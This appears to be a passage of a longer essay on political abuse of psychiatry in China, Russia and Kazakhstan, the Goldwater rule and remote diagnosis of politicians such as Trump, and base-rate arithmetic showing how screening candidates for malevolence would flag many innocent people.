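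Accounts differ on how systematic the abuse has been. *Dangerous Minds* (Munro, 2002) quotes Jia Yicheng, then China's most senior forensic psychiatrist, as saying in 1998 that practices like the Soviet ones had occurred "in certain parts of China", which suggests local lapses. Wang Wanxing, a former inmate who founded a campaign group in Germany, says in *Mental Hospitals 'Abuse Rights'* that the government widely uses psychiatric institutions to silence people who complain too loudly about official wrongdoing. Mou and Gardner also call the practice routine and widespread, citing 109 named hospitals in 21 provinces, municipalities and regions.

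The cases are too widespread to be the work of a few rogue hospitals, but that doesn't show that Beijing gives the orders. Most of the victims had quarrelled with local officials, whose superiors expect them to keep complainants out of the capital. Nicola MacBean of The Rights Practice, a human-rights organisation in London, told the BBC that psychiatric hospital is "too easy and too useful a tool for the local authorities". Thousands of officials with the same incentive and access to psychiatric hospitals could produce this pattern without a central plan. The present evidence fits that explanation at least as well as it fits a directive from Beijing.

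### Diagnoses for money

Some Chinese hospitals also give false diagnoses for money. In February 2026 the National Healthcare Security Administration, which oversees medical insurance, ordered a review of every psychiatric institution in the country. CNA's *China probes mental hospitals over reports patients are being locked up* describes how a Beijing News reporter found hospitals in Hubei province offering free admission, inventing diagnoses and billing the insurance fund for treatment that nobody received. One staff member said the invented charges came to about 130 yuan (roughly 19 US dollars) per patient per day. A caretaker said the hospital had given him an alcohol-related diagnosis so it could list him as a patient. Some patients were over 70 and only wanted free care, but others were cut off from the outside world for years. The reporter also saw staff hit patients and tie them to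 beds.

The hospitals could certify an illness, the certificate was worth money, and hardly anyone checked it, so these people could be locked up without any politician needing it. Anyone else who wants a person certified can exploit the same weakness. Huang Xuetao, a lawyer who helped to draft the 2013 law, says in the report that BioEdge summarises that people with money and a motive can send someone to a psychiatric hospital. The police put Deng Fuquan in hospital for political reasons. When they agreed to release him, he says, the hospital kept finding excuses to hold him because it wanted the income, and the police had to press it to let him go.

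Psychiatry is also abused in several other post-Soviet countries. Van Voren (2015), in *Is there a resumption of political psychiatry in the former Soviet Union?*, lists causes of abuse since 1991, including the sale of diagnoses, the profession's poor knowledge of medical ethics, patients' lack of effective rights, and a worsening political climate in which local authorities feel safe to use psychiatry again. Civic Solidarity Platform (2017) also reported a trade in false diagnoses and warned that some former Soviet republics might return to a government policy of abuse.

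### Russia since the invasion of Ukraine

In Russia the number of known cases rose sharply after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Van Voren's organisation, the Federation Global Initiative on Psychiatry, keeps a list of cases with the Andrei Sakharov Research Center in Lithuania. The Reuters article *In Russia dozens of dissenters are held as psychiatric patients* gives van Voren's count as about five cases a year between 2015 and 2021 and about 23 a year since. By autumn 2025 the list held 112 cases involving 109 people, 43 of whom were still confined, according to the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt. New cases peaked in 2023 at 38, of which 26 were directly linked to criticism of the war.

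The Andrei Sakharov Research Center's *Political abuse of Psychiatry in Russia* relies on public sources, including the Russian human-rights groups Memorial and OVD-Info, rather than first-hand access to Russia. Memorial's figure of 48 people in compulsory treatment in early 2025 is therefore not an independent check on its list. OVD-Info has counted 84 defendants in political cases whom courts ordered into treatment, but published accounts disagree about when the count begins. Meduza's *Has Russian punitive psychiatry returned?* (2026) counts all 84 from 2022, while the Russian investigative outlet The Insider gives 84 as the overall total and reports that a little over 60 came after the invasion.

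*You're Not Getting Out of Here*, a 2026 report by the human-rights project APUS, is the most detailed recent study. It draws on two years of interviews with prisoners in psychiatric wards, their lawyers, psychiatrists and former prison staff. It documents routine restraint, forced sedation, and beatings of patients by inmates working as orderlies. Compulsory treatment has no end date, and a patient leaves only when a medical commission decides he has improved. Sergei Pribylov, an activist who spent two years in a hospital near Moscow, said that patients had to admit their illness and repent to get out, and that he would have preferred a labour camp, even for a longer term.

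Two APUS authors nevertheless told Meduza that the Soviet system has not come back. Doctors now usually work from a defendant's existing medical history instead of inventing a diagnosis such as sluggish schizophrenia. The state rarely sends prominent critics to hospital. A prosecutor asked for the human-rights activist Oleg Orlov to be treated, for example, but he was not. The government can use prison terms, fines and "foreign agent" labels against its critics, so it doesn't need to call them mad. Both authors blame the cruelty in the wards more on institutional habit than on orders from above. One thinks psychiatric cases have multiplied mainly because political prosecutions have.

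The figures support the view that political defendants are sent for psychiatric treatment on a smaller scale today than in the Soviet Union. OVD-Info counted 1,155 people facing criminal charges for opposing the war by early 2025. If a little over 60 political defendants had been sent for treatment since the invasion, that is about one in twenty, and the true share is lower because some of the 60 faced charges unrelated to the war. The KGB's own figure for the share among comparable arrests in the 1970s was half.

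Mariana Katzarova, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in Russia, disagrees. Petriv, in *Russia Uses Soviet-Era Psychiatry to Silence Anti-War Voices, UN Report Says*, quotes her as saying that punitive psychiatry "has returned as an instrument against anti-war voices". The disagreement is partly about words, since the APUS authors agree that the state uses compulsory treatment against dissent and deny only that the Soviet conveyor-belt system has returned. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Expands Use of Soviet-Style Punitive Psychiatry Across Russia* argues that the victims have also changed, from famous dissidents in Soviet times to mostly people in the regions, whom foreigners seldom notice.

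APUS, however, seems too generous about the diagnoses themselves. In 2021 Grigory Ivanenko of St Petersburg threw a firecracker at a local official's car. Experts noted his "categorical judgements", inflated opinion of himself and distrust of others, and diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder. In 2024 the police arrested him over posters on the door of a military recruitment office. The posters showed a man in prison clothes and called him pompous, vengeful and contemptuous of other people's opinions. Investigators decided that the man was Vladimir Putin. In a new report, experts said that Ivanenko had delusions of fighting for justice, being persecuted and being especially important, and in June 2025 a court ordered compulsory treatment.

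This is close to the Soviet "reform delusions", and it is also relevant to screening for malevolence. Inflated self-importance is a sign of narcissism, and absolute moral certainty is one of the proposed signs of a fanatic. The examiners found both in Ivanenko, whose offence was describing the president's character in similar terms.

Almost any trait can be treated as a psychiatric symptom, even benevolence. Olga Suvorova, a campaigner on social and environmental issues in Krasnoyarsk, had accused a police officer of assault, and investigators charged her with making a false accusation. A psychiatric report seen by Reuters listed a "fixation on the desire to help other people" among her symptoms.

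Diena.lt also reports that a Russian health ministry order, due to take effect in March 2026, lets employers on their own initiative send workers for psychiatric examination if a doctor notices signs of a problem. Lawyers warned that employers could use the order against inconvenient staff, and thought teachers and other public employees were especially vulnerable.

### What a 99% approval rate proves

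Russian courts must approve involuntary admissions to psychiatric hospital, and they almost always do. The APUS authors calculated the figures for 2024 from court statistics, and The Insider published them:

| Type of application, 2024 | Cases | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary hospitalisation | 18,202 | 137 | 0.8% |
| Extension of a hospital stay | 1,112 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Involuntary examination | 812 | 59 | 7.3% |

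Judges granted the other 18,065 applications for hospitalisation in full, an approval rate of 99.2%. These are mostly ordinary psychiatric admissions. Political defendants normally reach hospital through an order in a criminal case instead, so the figures don't show how many patients are dissidents. Even if the 18,202 applications included all of the roughly 23 political cases a year, those cases would make up about 0.1% of the total.

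The rate also doesn't prove that judges approve whatever they are given. Hospitals may apply only when a patient is plainly very ill, in which case a careful judge would also approve nearly every application. Suppose that hospitals were wrong in 0.5% of cases, or 91 people. Judges could have caught every mistake and still refused 46 other applications. But if hospitals were wrong in 2% of cases, or 364 people, the same approval rate would mean that at least 227 people were wrongly sent to hospital, even if every refusal was correct.

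The figures show that judges stopped at most 137 wrongful admissions that year. They refused requests for an examination about nine or ten times as often as requests for admission, perhaps because they find it harder to refuse once a doctor has made a diagnosis, or perhaps because the requests for examination were weaker.

Choosing between these readings requires evidence about the hearings. Diena.lt reports that many patients never learn that they have a lawyer, and that lawyers often have trouble meeting their clients. In 2024, at a hearing inside the hospital, a judge ordered indefinite treatment for Olga Nedvetskaya, an opposition activist in Kaliningrad. Her lawyer says he could see the finished ruling in the judge's folder before the judge had decided. A defence lawyer's account of one hearing isn't conclusive, but together with the obstacles to legal help it makes the harsher reading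 more likely. The best test would be to have outside psychiatrists re-examine a sample of patients, as the American delegation did in 1989, but Russia now keeps independent researchers out of the wards, and the patients' files are sealed.

### The Vorontsov case in Kazakhstan

Yakov Vorontsov, a Russian Orthodox priest in Kazakhstan, opposed the invasion of Ukraine from the start, and his church suspended and later defrocked him. In late 2025 he and others founded an independent Orthodox community. The Justice Ministry refused to register it, and he sued. Days later, in February 2026, police searched his home, said they had found a powdered substance, and arrested him on drug charges. He says the drugs were planted.

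On 18 May a court in Almaty granted an investigator's request to move Vorontsov from pretrial detention to a psychiatric institution as a "security measure". According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Vorontsov had no documented history of mental illness or addiction, and neither he nor his lawyer was at the hearing. He appealed, but officials transferred him on 25 May, before a court could consider the appeal. Human Rights Watch's *Defrocked Priest's Case Goes to Trial in Kazakhstan* (2026) reports that he spent more than a month in the institution and then went back to an ordinary detention centre.

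The trial was closed. The Insider reported that the case had begun with two secret witnesses, and that the court excluded the testimony of one because the prosecution could not prove that he existed. On 7 October the court sentenced Vorontsov to four years for drug possession. Corley reports in *Kazakhstan*, written for the religious-freedom news service Forum 18, that three judges rejected Vorontsov's appeal on 18 November in a ten-minute hearing that officials did not let him attend, even by video.

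The court evidently considered him fit to stand trial and responsible for his actions, so his psychiatric detention did not end as such detentions usually did in the Soviet Union, with the patient declared too ill to be heard. He still spent a month in a closed ward. An examination can therefore punish someone even if the examiners report honestly. Screening laws would need to take this into account, because a politician under compulsory assessment loses time and reputation before anyone has reached a finding.

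### How the errors were corrected

Some examiners have resisted. The Krasnoyarsk hospital discharged Suvorova after three weeks with a document stating that she had no disorder. It did the same for Yekaterina Fatyanova, who had published an anti-war article in a small newspaper. Neither woman gained much beyond her release. Fatyanova had to resign from her job while she was in the hospital, and a court later sentenced her to two years of forced labour for the article, though she has appealed. The health ministry dismissed her complaints about the hospital, but a regional inspectorate warned it to obtain patients' informed consent.

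Chinese courts have rarely ruled in favour of people who sued over forced hospitalisation. The BBC searched the official database of court decisions and found 112 people who had sued the police, local governments or hospitals over it between 2013 and 2024. Two of them won. About 40% had previously complained about the authorities, so many of the others were probably in dispute with relatives or employers. The low success rate could partly reflect weak claims, but the database also seems to be censored, since five cases that the BBC had investigated were missing from it.

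Psychiatrists abroad have responded less firmly to Russia than they did to the Soviet Union. In *Resurgent trends in punitive psychiatry in the Russian Federation*, Smith, van Voren and Liebrenz (2024) point out that the European Psychiatric Association suspended the Russian psychiatric society after the invasion of Ukraine, while the World Psychiatric Association kept it as a member. They want both associations to set up panels of neutral experts to monitor forensic psychiatry around the world.

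They also write in their letter that court rulings in Switzerland, a democracy, may have allowed judges to order therapy for offenders without a validated psychiatric diagnosis. They stress that the circumstances are different, and they do not accuse Swiss judges of persecution. The legal weakness is still relevant to measures against malevolent people, because malevolence is not a recognised disorder. The Swiss rulings differ from the Soviet and Chinese cases mainly because critics can object to them openly. Two of the letter's three authors work at the University of Bern, and they could criticise their own country's courts in a medical journal. The Soviet authorities imprisoned Anatoly Koryagin, whose criticism had also appeared in a medical journal.

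## Diagnosing political leaders from a distance

The Soviet, Chinese and Russian authorities could have a psychiatrist examine their targets. People who fear a malevolent president usually can't, so some assess him from speeches, news reports and the accounts of people who know him. American psychiatrists have argued about this practice since 1964, when a magazine asked them whether a presidential candidate was fit for office.

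### The Fact poll

Barry Goldwater, a conservative senator from Arizona, won the Republican nomination for president in July 1964. Ralph Ginzburg, the publisher of the magazine *Fact*, and his editor Warren Boroson disliked the choice and decided to devote an issue to Goldwater's mind. The fullest account of what they did is the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in the libel suit that followed, *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (1969). The two men wrote to 12,356 psychiatrists to ask whether Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president, and most did not answer.

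| Reply | Number | Share of replies | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit | 1,189 | 49% | 10% |
| Fit | 657 | 27% | 5% |
| Did not know enough to say | 571 | 24% | 5% |
| No reply | 9,939 | | 80% |

The covering letter pushed readers towards one answer. It told them that psychiatrists preferred Goldwater's opponent, Lyndon Johnson, by ten to one, and that Goldwater had suffered "two nervous breakdowns". Ginzburg's only source for the breakdowns was two magazine articles. The letter also asked whether Goldwater seemed "callous to the downtrodden and needy", which turned a dispute about welfare policy into a question about a symptom of psychopathy.

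Some of those who replied had no doubts. Levin's *Goldwater Rule's Origins Based on Long-Ago Controversy* (Psychiatric News, 2016) quotes one who thought Goldwater had a chronic psychosis and another who compared his "pathological makeup" with that of Hitler and Stalin. None of the psychiatrists Levin quotes as calling Goldwater ill had ever met him. Time's *The Couch & the Stump* reported that two thirds were willing to have their names printed, but the court record shows that 1,749 of the 2,417 replies were unsigned. Ginzburg printed many anonymous letters as "name withheld", as if the doctors had signed them.

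Ginzburg also rewrote survey replies, merged some of them and cut passages favourable to Goldwater. Boroson had underlined damaging statements in press articles and skipped compliments in the same paragraphs. Before either man had done any research, Boroson had written to a union leader that the profile would trace Goldwater's temper to doubts about his masculinity. Ginzburg, whose only training in psychology was two college courses, concluded that Goldwater was paranoid. Before he published, he read a warning from the American Psychiatric Association (APA) that the survey was invalid because nobody had examined the candidate.

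Goldwater lost the election and sued. As a public figure he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendants knew their statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. The jury awarded him one dollar in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, $50,000 of it against the magazine and $25,000 against Ginzburg. The Second Circuit upheld the award in 1969, and a further appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court failed in 1970. The appeal judges accepted that a candidate's mental stability matters greatly to voters when a president controls nuclear weapons. They upheld the award because the publishers had been dishonest, and did not decide whether an honest psychiatrist could have judged Goldwater from his speeches.

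The poll gives a rough idea of how far politics shaped the answers. Suppose that the 1,846 psychiatrists who gave a verdict also preferred Johnson by ten to one. About 168 would then have been Goldwater supporters. Even if all 168 called him fit, so did about 490 who preferred Johnson. The calculation is crude, because people who answer a loaded letter may not resemble their colleagues, but it suggests that partisanship influenced many of the replies without determining all of them. Joseph Schachter, for example, told Fact that he found Goldwater somewhat frightening but could not honestly call him psychologically unfit.

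### What the Goldwater rule forbids

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association added Section 7.3, now known as the Goldwater rule, to its code of ethics. Under the rule, psychiatrists may speak publicly about psychiatric matters in general, but it is unethical for them to offer "a professional opinion" on a public figure without having examined the person and obtained "proper authorization" to speak. The rule binds only the association's members. Other organisations and professions may set their own standards, according to *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* in Psychiatric News. The American Psychological Association, a separate body, has no explicit equivalent.

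In March 2017, two months after Donald Trump first took office, the APA's ethics committee published an opinion saying that a professional opinion can include a psychiatrist's view of someone's mood, behaviour or speech, as well as a diagnosis. According to The Hospitalist's *Goldwater redux*, several prominent psychiatrists complained that the association had broadened the Goldwater Rule. Critics had argued that psychiatrists could describe a politician in psychological terms without naming a disorder, and the new opinion ruled this out. Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* replies that the 1973 text never mentioned diagnosis. The wording supports that defence, but in practice psychiatrists who had relied on the narrower reading lost some freedom to speak.

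Psychiatrists may still criticise a president. The committee's opinion, quoted on PsychiatryOnline, allows them to speak "as any other citizen". They may call a president cruel, but may not present this as a medical finding.

### Arguments over the rule

Defenders of the rule object first to diagnosis without an examination. Thomas Stach, who received the Fact questionnaire and demanded an apology, said that no psychiatrist could reach such a conclusion without seeing the person. The rule also requires authorisation, which protects the person's right to decide who examines him and who hears the result. Defenders also expect partisan use of such diagnoses. Daniel Blain, the APA's president in 1964, called the replies to the questionnaire a "hodge-podge" of personal political opinions with no scientific validity.

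The last argument is that diagnosing politicians from a distance can harm other patients. If commentators treat a diagnosis as proof that a politician is unfit, they imply that anyone with a psychiatric condition should be barred from certain opportunities. An article on PsychiatryOnline notes that this reinforces the discrimination patients already face. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law objects that Maria Oquendo, the APA's president in 2016, called breaches of the rule stigmatising without explaining why. The complaint was fair when she made the remark, but the association has since given its reasons.

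The best-known opponent of the rule is Bandy Lee, a forensic psychiatrist. She edited *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump*, a 2017 collection of assessments by psychiatrists and other mental-health professionals. *The Case of Donald Trump and the Goldwater Rule* credits the book with starting a spirited debate within the profession. Lee later lost her post at Yale. The celebrity magazine OK! attributes this to her comments on a man she had not examined, but cites neither the university nor a court (*Donald Trump in Need of 'Hospital-Level Care'*, 2026).

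Lee and her allies argue that doctors have a duty to warn. They rely on *Tarasoff*, in which the California Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The precedent does not fit well, because such a therapist knows something dangerous that the potential victim and the police do not. Psychiatrists who watch a president on television have no such private information, and he is not their patient. Geddry notes in *No Diagnosis Required* (2026) that the clinicians are making a moral argument and do not claim a legal duty. They think professional discretion should have limits when the danger involves nuclear weapons.

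The moral version is stronger, but it depends on the psychiatrists seeing something in the footage that other viewers miss. They may well do so. A neurologist might recognise a sign of illness in a stranger's walk, and it would be odd to forbid her to mention it. The proper thing for her to say would be that the man should see a doctor. Twenty psychiatrists and other specialists did roughly this on 20 May 2026, when they wrote to the White House physician asking for a full neuropsychiatric examination of Trump and a briefing for Congress. *Twenty Prominent Psychological Doctors Write to White House Physician* (Lee, 2026) adds that a military doctor cannot independently evaluate his commander-in-chief, and that earlier physicians hid the severity of Woodrow Wilson's stroke and the extent of Franklin Roosevelt's disability.

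A serious objection to relying on official examinations alone is that only doctors who work for a president can examine him. Lee proposes giving outside experts access, but that raises the question of who would choose them. The Goldwater rule does not address this, since it covers psychiatrists who speak without an examination. In-person examinations can also be abused, as when the Serbsky Institute examined Grigorenko and declared him mentally ill.

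Critics also dispute the rule's scientific premise. The psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam argue that records and informants can be better evidence than an interview. Their argument is especially strong for dark traits, because a manipulative person may lie in an interview, as Althaus and Baumann warned. A politician's record may also cover decades and include the testimony of hundreds of people.

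But the assessor has to choose what to use from that record, and Boroson's underlining shows how easy it is to choose badly. Most of what is publicly known about a politician comes from allies, rivals and journalists who wanted to make him look good or bad. In an ordinary workplace, former colleagues can answer a standard set of questions in confidence. Any advantage of records over interviews found in studies of ordinary people may shrink when the subject is a president and the people who know him have taken sides.

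### Ratings by experts and voters

Researchers who study many leaders at once often ask experts to score each one on a personality questionnaire. The political scientists Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared autocrats with other politicians in this way and found that the autocrats scored higher on dark traits. This could be because callous people are more likely to rule as autocrats, or because experts infer callousness from the fact that a ruler jails his opponents. In the second case, the rating would mostly restate his conduct and could not have served as a warning before he took power.

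Using more raters reduces random error but not a bias the raters share. Suppose 100 experts score a leader's callousness from 1 to 5, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If those errors are independent, averaging reduces the random error to 1/√100, or 0.1 points. But if the experts all dislike the leader, and this adds half a point to every score, the average will still be half a point too high, and its small margin of error will make it look more trustworthy than it is. The 1964 poll had this weakness, because it drew on a profession that favoured Johnson by ten to one, while about two thirds of doctors in general preferred Goldwater.

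To measure how much raters' politics affect their scores, a study needs raters from both parties to score leaders from both parties on the same questions. If Democrats and Republicans differ by half a point on a leader whom experts place one point above average, up to half of that one point could come from the choice of raters. Even a small gap between the parties would not prove the score right, since both groups may have seen the same misleading coverage.

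Opinion polls are even weaker evidence. In April 2026, 36 doctors called for Trump's removal. Lee published the press release as *Medical Experts Declare President Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026), under a heading saying that the experts agreed with the people. She cited a Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos poll in which 59% of Americans said that Trump lacked the mental sharpness to lead and 40% said he had it. In the same poll, 54% said he was not a strong leader and 67% said he did not consider important decisions carefully. His disapproval rating had also reached a new high. Respondents may have been expressing their overall opinion of him in each answer rather than assessing his mental sharpness separately.

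### Trump's doctors at a distance

*Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026), published by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), reproduces the statement that the 36 doctors issued on 30 April. The signatories acknowledged that none of them had examined Trump and said that making a formal diagnosis was not their role. They then described "grandiose and delusional beliefs", cognitive decline and severely impaired impulse control, and gave their expert opinion that he was mentally unfit to be president. They avoided naming a disease, but the 2017 interpretation forbids APA members to give this kind of opinion even without a diagnosis.

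The doctors also insisted that their statement was medical, not political, and that they included both Republicans and Democrats. The offices of two Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Jack Reed, entered it into the Congressional Record. Lee said in the Between The Lines interview *Trump's Mental Instability and Unilateral Presidential Powers Risk Global Catastrophe* that the senators had asked for the statement. A request from the opposition makes it harder to believe that the statement was not political, though it does not make the doctors wrong.

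In October, shortly before the midterm elections, Lee said that Trump needed "hospital-level care". IBTimes UK's *Psychiatrist Claims Trump Needs 'Hospital-Level Care' Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that her June 2024 assessment gave him 35 points on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, prorated to 36 out of a possible 40. (Prorating adjusts a total for items that the assessor could not score.) The outlet did not verify the score or the method. Lee said that the assessment was meant for the judge who was about to sentence Trump for falsifying business records, and that he could have acted on her group's recommendation of the maximum sentence. The judge instead imposed an unconditional discharge, with no prison, fine or probation.

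If the judge had followed the recommendation, the court would have imprisoned a politician partly because of a personality score that a long-standing critic had compiled without an examination. Lee may sincerely believe the score is accurate, and sentencing courts do consider how dangerous a defendant is. But any group of psychologists who disliked a defendant could use the same procedure, relying on newspaper reports.

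The psychologist Vincent Greenwood also called Trump a clinical psychopath that month without having examined him. The White House spokesman Davis Ingle accused Greenwood of "armchair diagnosis for political purposes" and, in the same sentence, told him to seek psychiatric help for "his severe case of Trump Derangement Syndrome", according to IBTimes UK's *Clinical Psychologist Argues Donald Trump Is So 'Dangerous'*.

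### Trump derangement syndrome

The phrase "Trump derangement syndrome" began as an insult. The Fulcrum's *Trump Derangement Syndrome* traces it to an August 2015 column by Esther Goldberg and counts at least 90 uses by Trump on his social network, Truth Social. In 2025, Republican legislators tried to write the phrase into law.

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 2589* (2025), sponsored by five state senators, would have added "Trump derangement syndrome" to the state's definition of mental illness. It described the syndrome as "the acute onset of paranoia in otherwise normal persons" in reaction to Trump's policies and presidencies. The bill listed intense verbal hostility towards Trump and violence against his supporters or symbols as expressions of the syndrome, but did not clearly require both. Existing law covers only disorders that appear on an official list of diagnoses and seriously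 limit a person's daily life. The bill seems to have exempted the new syndrome from both conditions.

Its description also included an inability to tell "legitimate policy differences" from "signs of psychic pathology" in Trump's behaviour. Calling the president mentally ill would therefore have been a symptom. The 36 doctors' statement would have been grounds for diagnosing them, much as Soviet psychiatrists recorded Borisov's complaints about his hospital as evidence of his illness.

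The bill was less dangerous in practice than its wording suggests. It amended definitions used for mental-health services but did not change the separate chapter under which Minnesota courts commit people to hospital, so it would not by itself have let anyone lock up a critic. CBS News' *Minnesota Republicans' bill to define "Trump derangement syndrome" as mental illness* reported a backlash from people who thought the bill trivialised mental health care. The bill also stalled. The last action recorded in FastDemocracy's *Trump Derangement Syndrome addition to the definition of mental illness* (2025) came a week after its introduction, when the senate removed one sponsor's name.

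In May 2025, Warren Davidson of Ohio introduced the federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *Trump Derangement Syndrome Research Act of 2025*. It would direct the National Institutes of Health to study the syndrome's origins and effects, look for "patient zero" and explore possible interventions. Davidson's office said that the syndrome had divided families and led to violence, including two attempts to assassinate Trump. The bill defines the syndrome as a phenomenon characterised by "intense emotional or cognitive reactions to Donald J. Trump". Read literally, this definition also covers intense admiration for him. Balter's *Trump Derangement Syndrome (TDS) Research Act still stuck in committee* reports that the responsible House committee has held no hearing on the bill.

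The idea persisted after the bills. In May 2026 Trump said he was hearing that the syndrome "is actually a disease", RadarOnline reported. In October the psychiatrist Carole Lieberman campaigned to have it considered for the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the APA's catalogue of mental disorders. IBTimes UK's *Psychiatrist Warns Trump Derangement Syndrome Is 'Deadly Serious'* (2026) describes a survey that accompanied her campaign and that she helped to write up. Of 1,250 registered voters, 38% reported reactions that the pollsters classed as the syndrome. A definition that fits more than a third of the electorate includes ordinary political opposition, and a government that adopted it could label most of its opponents mentally ill.

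The campaign to label Trump's critics is currently more dangerous than the campaign to label Trump. The Minnesota bill would have applied a label to private citizens on behalf of the party that held the presidency, while Trump's critics apply their labels to the most powerful man in the country, who can answer them. But both sides treat hostile speech as a symptom, and each could use a law on malevolent or deranged people against its opponents if it controlled the examiners.

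### Conduct, probability and diagnosis

Observers can describe a leader's conduct from a distance quite reliably. The 36 doctors mention 150 social media posts in one night, which anyone can count. But they also call his late-night messages "manic-like", a clinical judgement that another psychiatrist might reject. Voters, legislators and judges can respond to threats or illegal orders without a diagnosis, so a record of the leader's conduct is often enough for their decisions.

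Estimating the probability that a leader has a disorder, or will do what people fear, requires knowing how often people with the same observable signs had the disorder or did those things. Researchers have followed up many prisoners scored on the psychopathy checklist, but only 45 people have been president of the United States, and nobody scored most of them while they were in office. A checklist score of 36 out of 40 therefore cannot be converted into a probability that a president will start a war. Lee's prediction that an election defeat would make Trump "more aggressive and more demanding" is at least a forecast, but she would need to say how likely it was and how to measure aggression before the public could check it.

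A diagnosis needs evidence that video does not provide. In *Hate Trump all you want*, a newspaper opinion article from the day before the midterms, Reddy (2026) calls diagnosis from a distance bad science and says that fitness is a matter for medical evidence. The twenty specialists who wrote to the White House physician also wanted medical evidence, and Representative Jamie Raskin has proposed a bill, described by Lee (2026) in *Urgent Warning to Congressional Leaders*, to create a commission that could examine the president. When American doctors examined Grigorenko, they found that he had suffered a small stroke that had not affected his thinking. Neither fact was evident from his speeches. The doctors who saw Trump apparently fall asleep in public had no comparable tests to consult, and a man of 79 dozing off looks much the same on film whether the cause is dementia, medication, a sleep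 disorder or a late night.

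## How many innocent people a test for rare traits would flag

Even a psychologist who examines candidates in person, with a good test and no political motive, will misjudge some of them. The number depends partly on the quality of the test and partly on how common the trait is.

Psychologists usually describe a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the trait whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the trait whom it clears. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a test for malevolence would miss 10 of every 100 malevolent people and wrongly flag 5 of every 100 others.

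Neither number gives the probability that a flagged candidate is malevolent. That probability is the positive predictive value. It also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the population that really has the trait. Bayes' rule combines the three:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top of the fraction is the share of the population that the test flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

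Meehl and Rosen applied this reasoning to psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse sensitivity with predictive value. Someone who makes this mistake thinks that because 90% of malevolent people fail the test, a person who fails it is 90% likely to be malevolent.

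### The same test in three populations

The table applies the invented test, with its 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, to three groups.

| Group | Malevolent people | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people, base rate 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 100,000 people, base rate 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 candidates, base rate 10% | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

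If 1% of people are malevolent, about 85% of those the test flags are innocent, even if nobody cheats and the test works as designed. Out of 100,000 people, 99,000 are harmless, so even a small error rate means thousands of them are flagged. If only 1 in 10,000 people is malevolent, the test flags more than 500 innocent people for every malevolent one.

Candidates for high office are the best case for screening. If malevolent people seek office much more often than others do, two out of three flagged candidates would be malevolent. The test would still bar 45 innocent people and let ten malevolent ones through.

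Meehl and Rosen argued that a useful test must produce more correct decisions than people could make from the base rate alone. At a base rate of 1%, an official who declared all 100,000 people harmless would be right about 99,000 of them, while the test would classify 94,950 correctly.

Making the test more sensitive hardly helps. At the 1% base rate, catching every malevolent person would raise the share of correct flags only from 15% to 17%. Specificity matters much more. For half the flags to be correct, the test would need a specificity of about 99.1% at that base rate, and about 99.99% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

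### Adding a second test

One remedy is to test the flagged people again. At the 1% base rate, a second test of the same quality would flag 810 of the 900 malevolent people and about 248 of the 4,950 innocent ones. About 77% of the people who failed both tests would be malevolent. But the two tests together would miss 190 malevolent people, up from 100 with one test.

This calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, so that innocent people who failed the first are no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. But whatever misled the first examiner will often mislead the second. In the invented case of Marta Lind, the mayor barred from a presidential election, another panel would read the same file and hear from the same two resentful former employees. If half of the innocent people who failed the first test also failed the second, there would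 be 2,475 false flags, and only 25% of all flags would be correct.

In *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, a review of methods for predicting violence, Buchanan (2008) found that combining several instruments does not seem to improve predictions. One likely reason is that they rely on much of the same information, above all a person's past offences. Some instruments even include others. The VRAG, a statistical guide to the risk of violence, includes the score from the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, so an examiner's mistake on the checklist carries over into the VRAG.

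### When a probability justifies acting

Whether 15% or 67% is enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is malevolent, C_FP the cost of acting against a harmless person (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of leaving a malevolent one alone (a false negative). Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it does damage only if the person is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

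p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If barring an innocent candidate is as bad as admitting a malevolent one, one should bar a candidate only when the probability that they are malevolent is above 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%, which even the test of candidates does not reach. If missing a malevolent person is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%, and a 15% probability is enough.

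Whoever estimates the costs therefore has great power over the formula's result. Anyone who fears an immortal dictator like Stalin, as Althaus and Baumann do, can make C_FN almost as large as they like. Suppose they set it at 999 times C_FP, which puts the threshold at 0.1%. At the 1% base rate, slightly more than 0.1% of the people whom the test clears are malevolent, so the formula would exclude everybody, including those who passed.

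That absurd result comes partly from ignoring who takes the job after an exclusion. If the replacement is just as likely to be malevolent, the exclusion has achieved nothing. C_FP is also easy to underestimate. It includes the loss to voters as well as to the candidate, and if a ruler can use the screening system to remove honest rivals, it may include some of the disasters the system is supposed to prevent.

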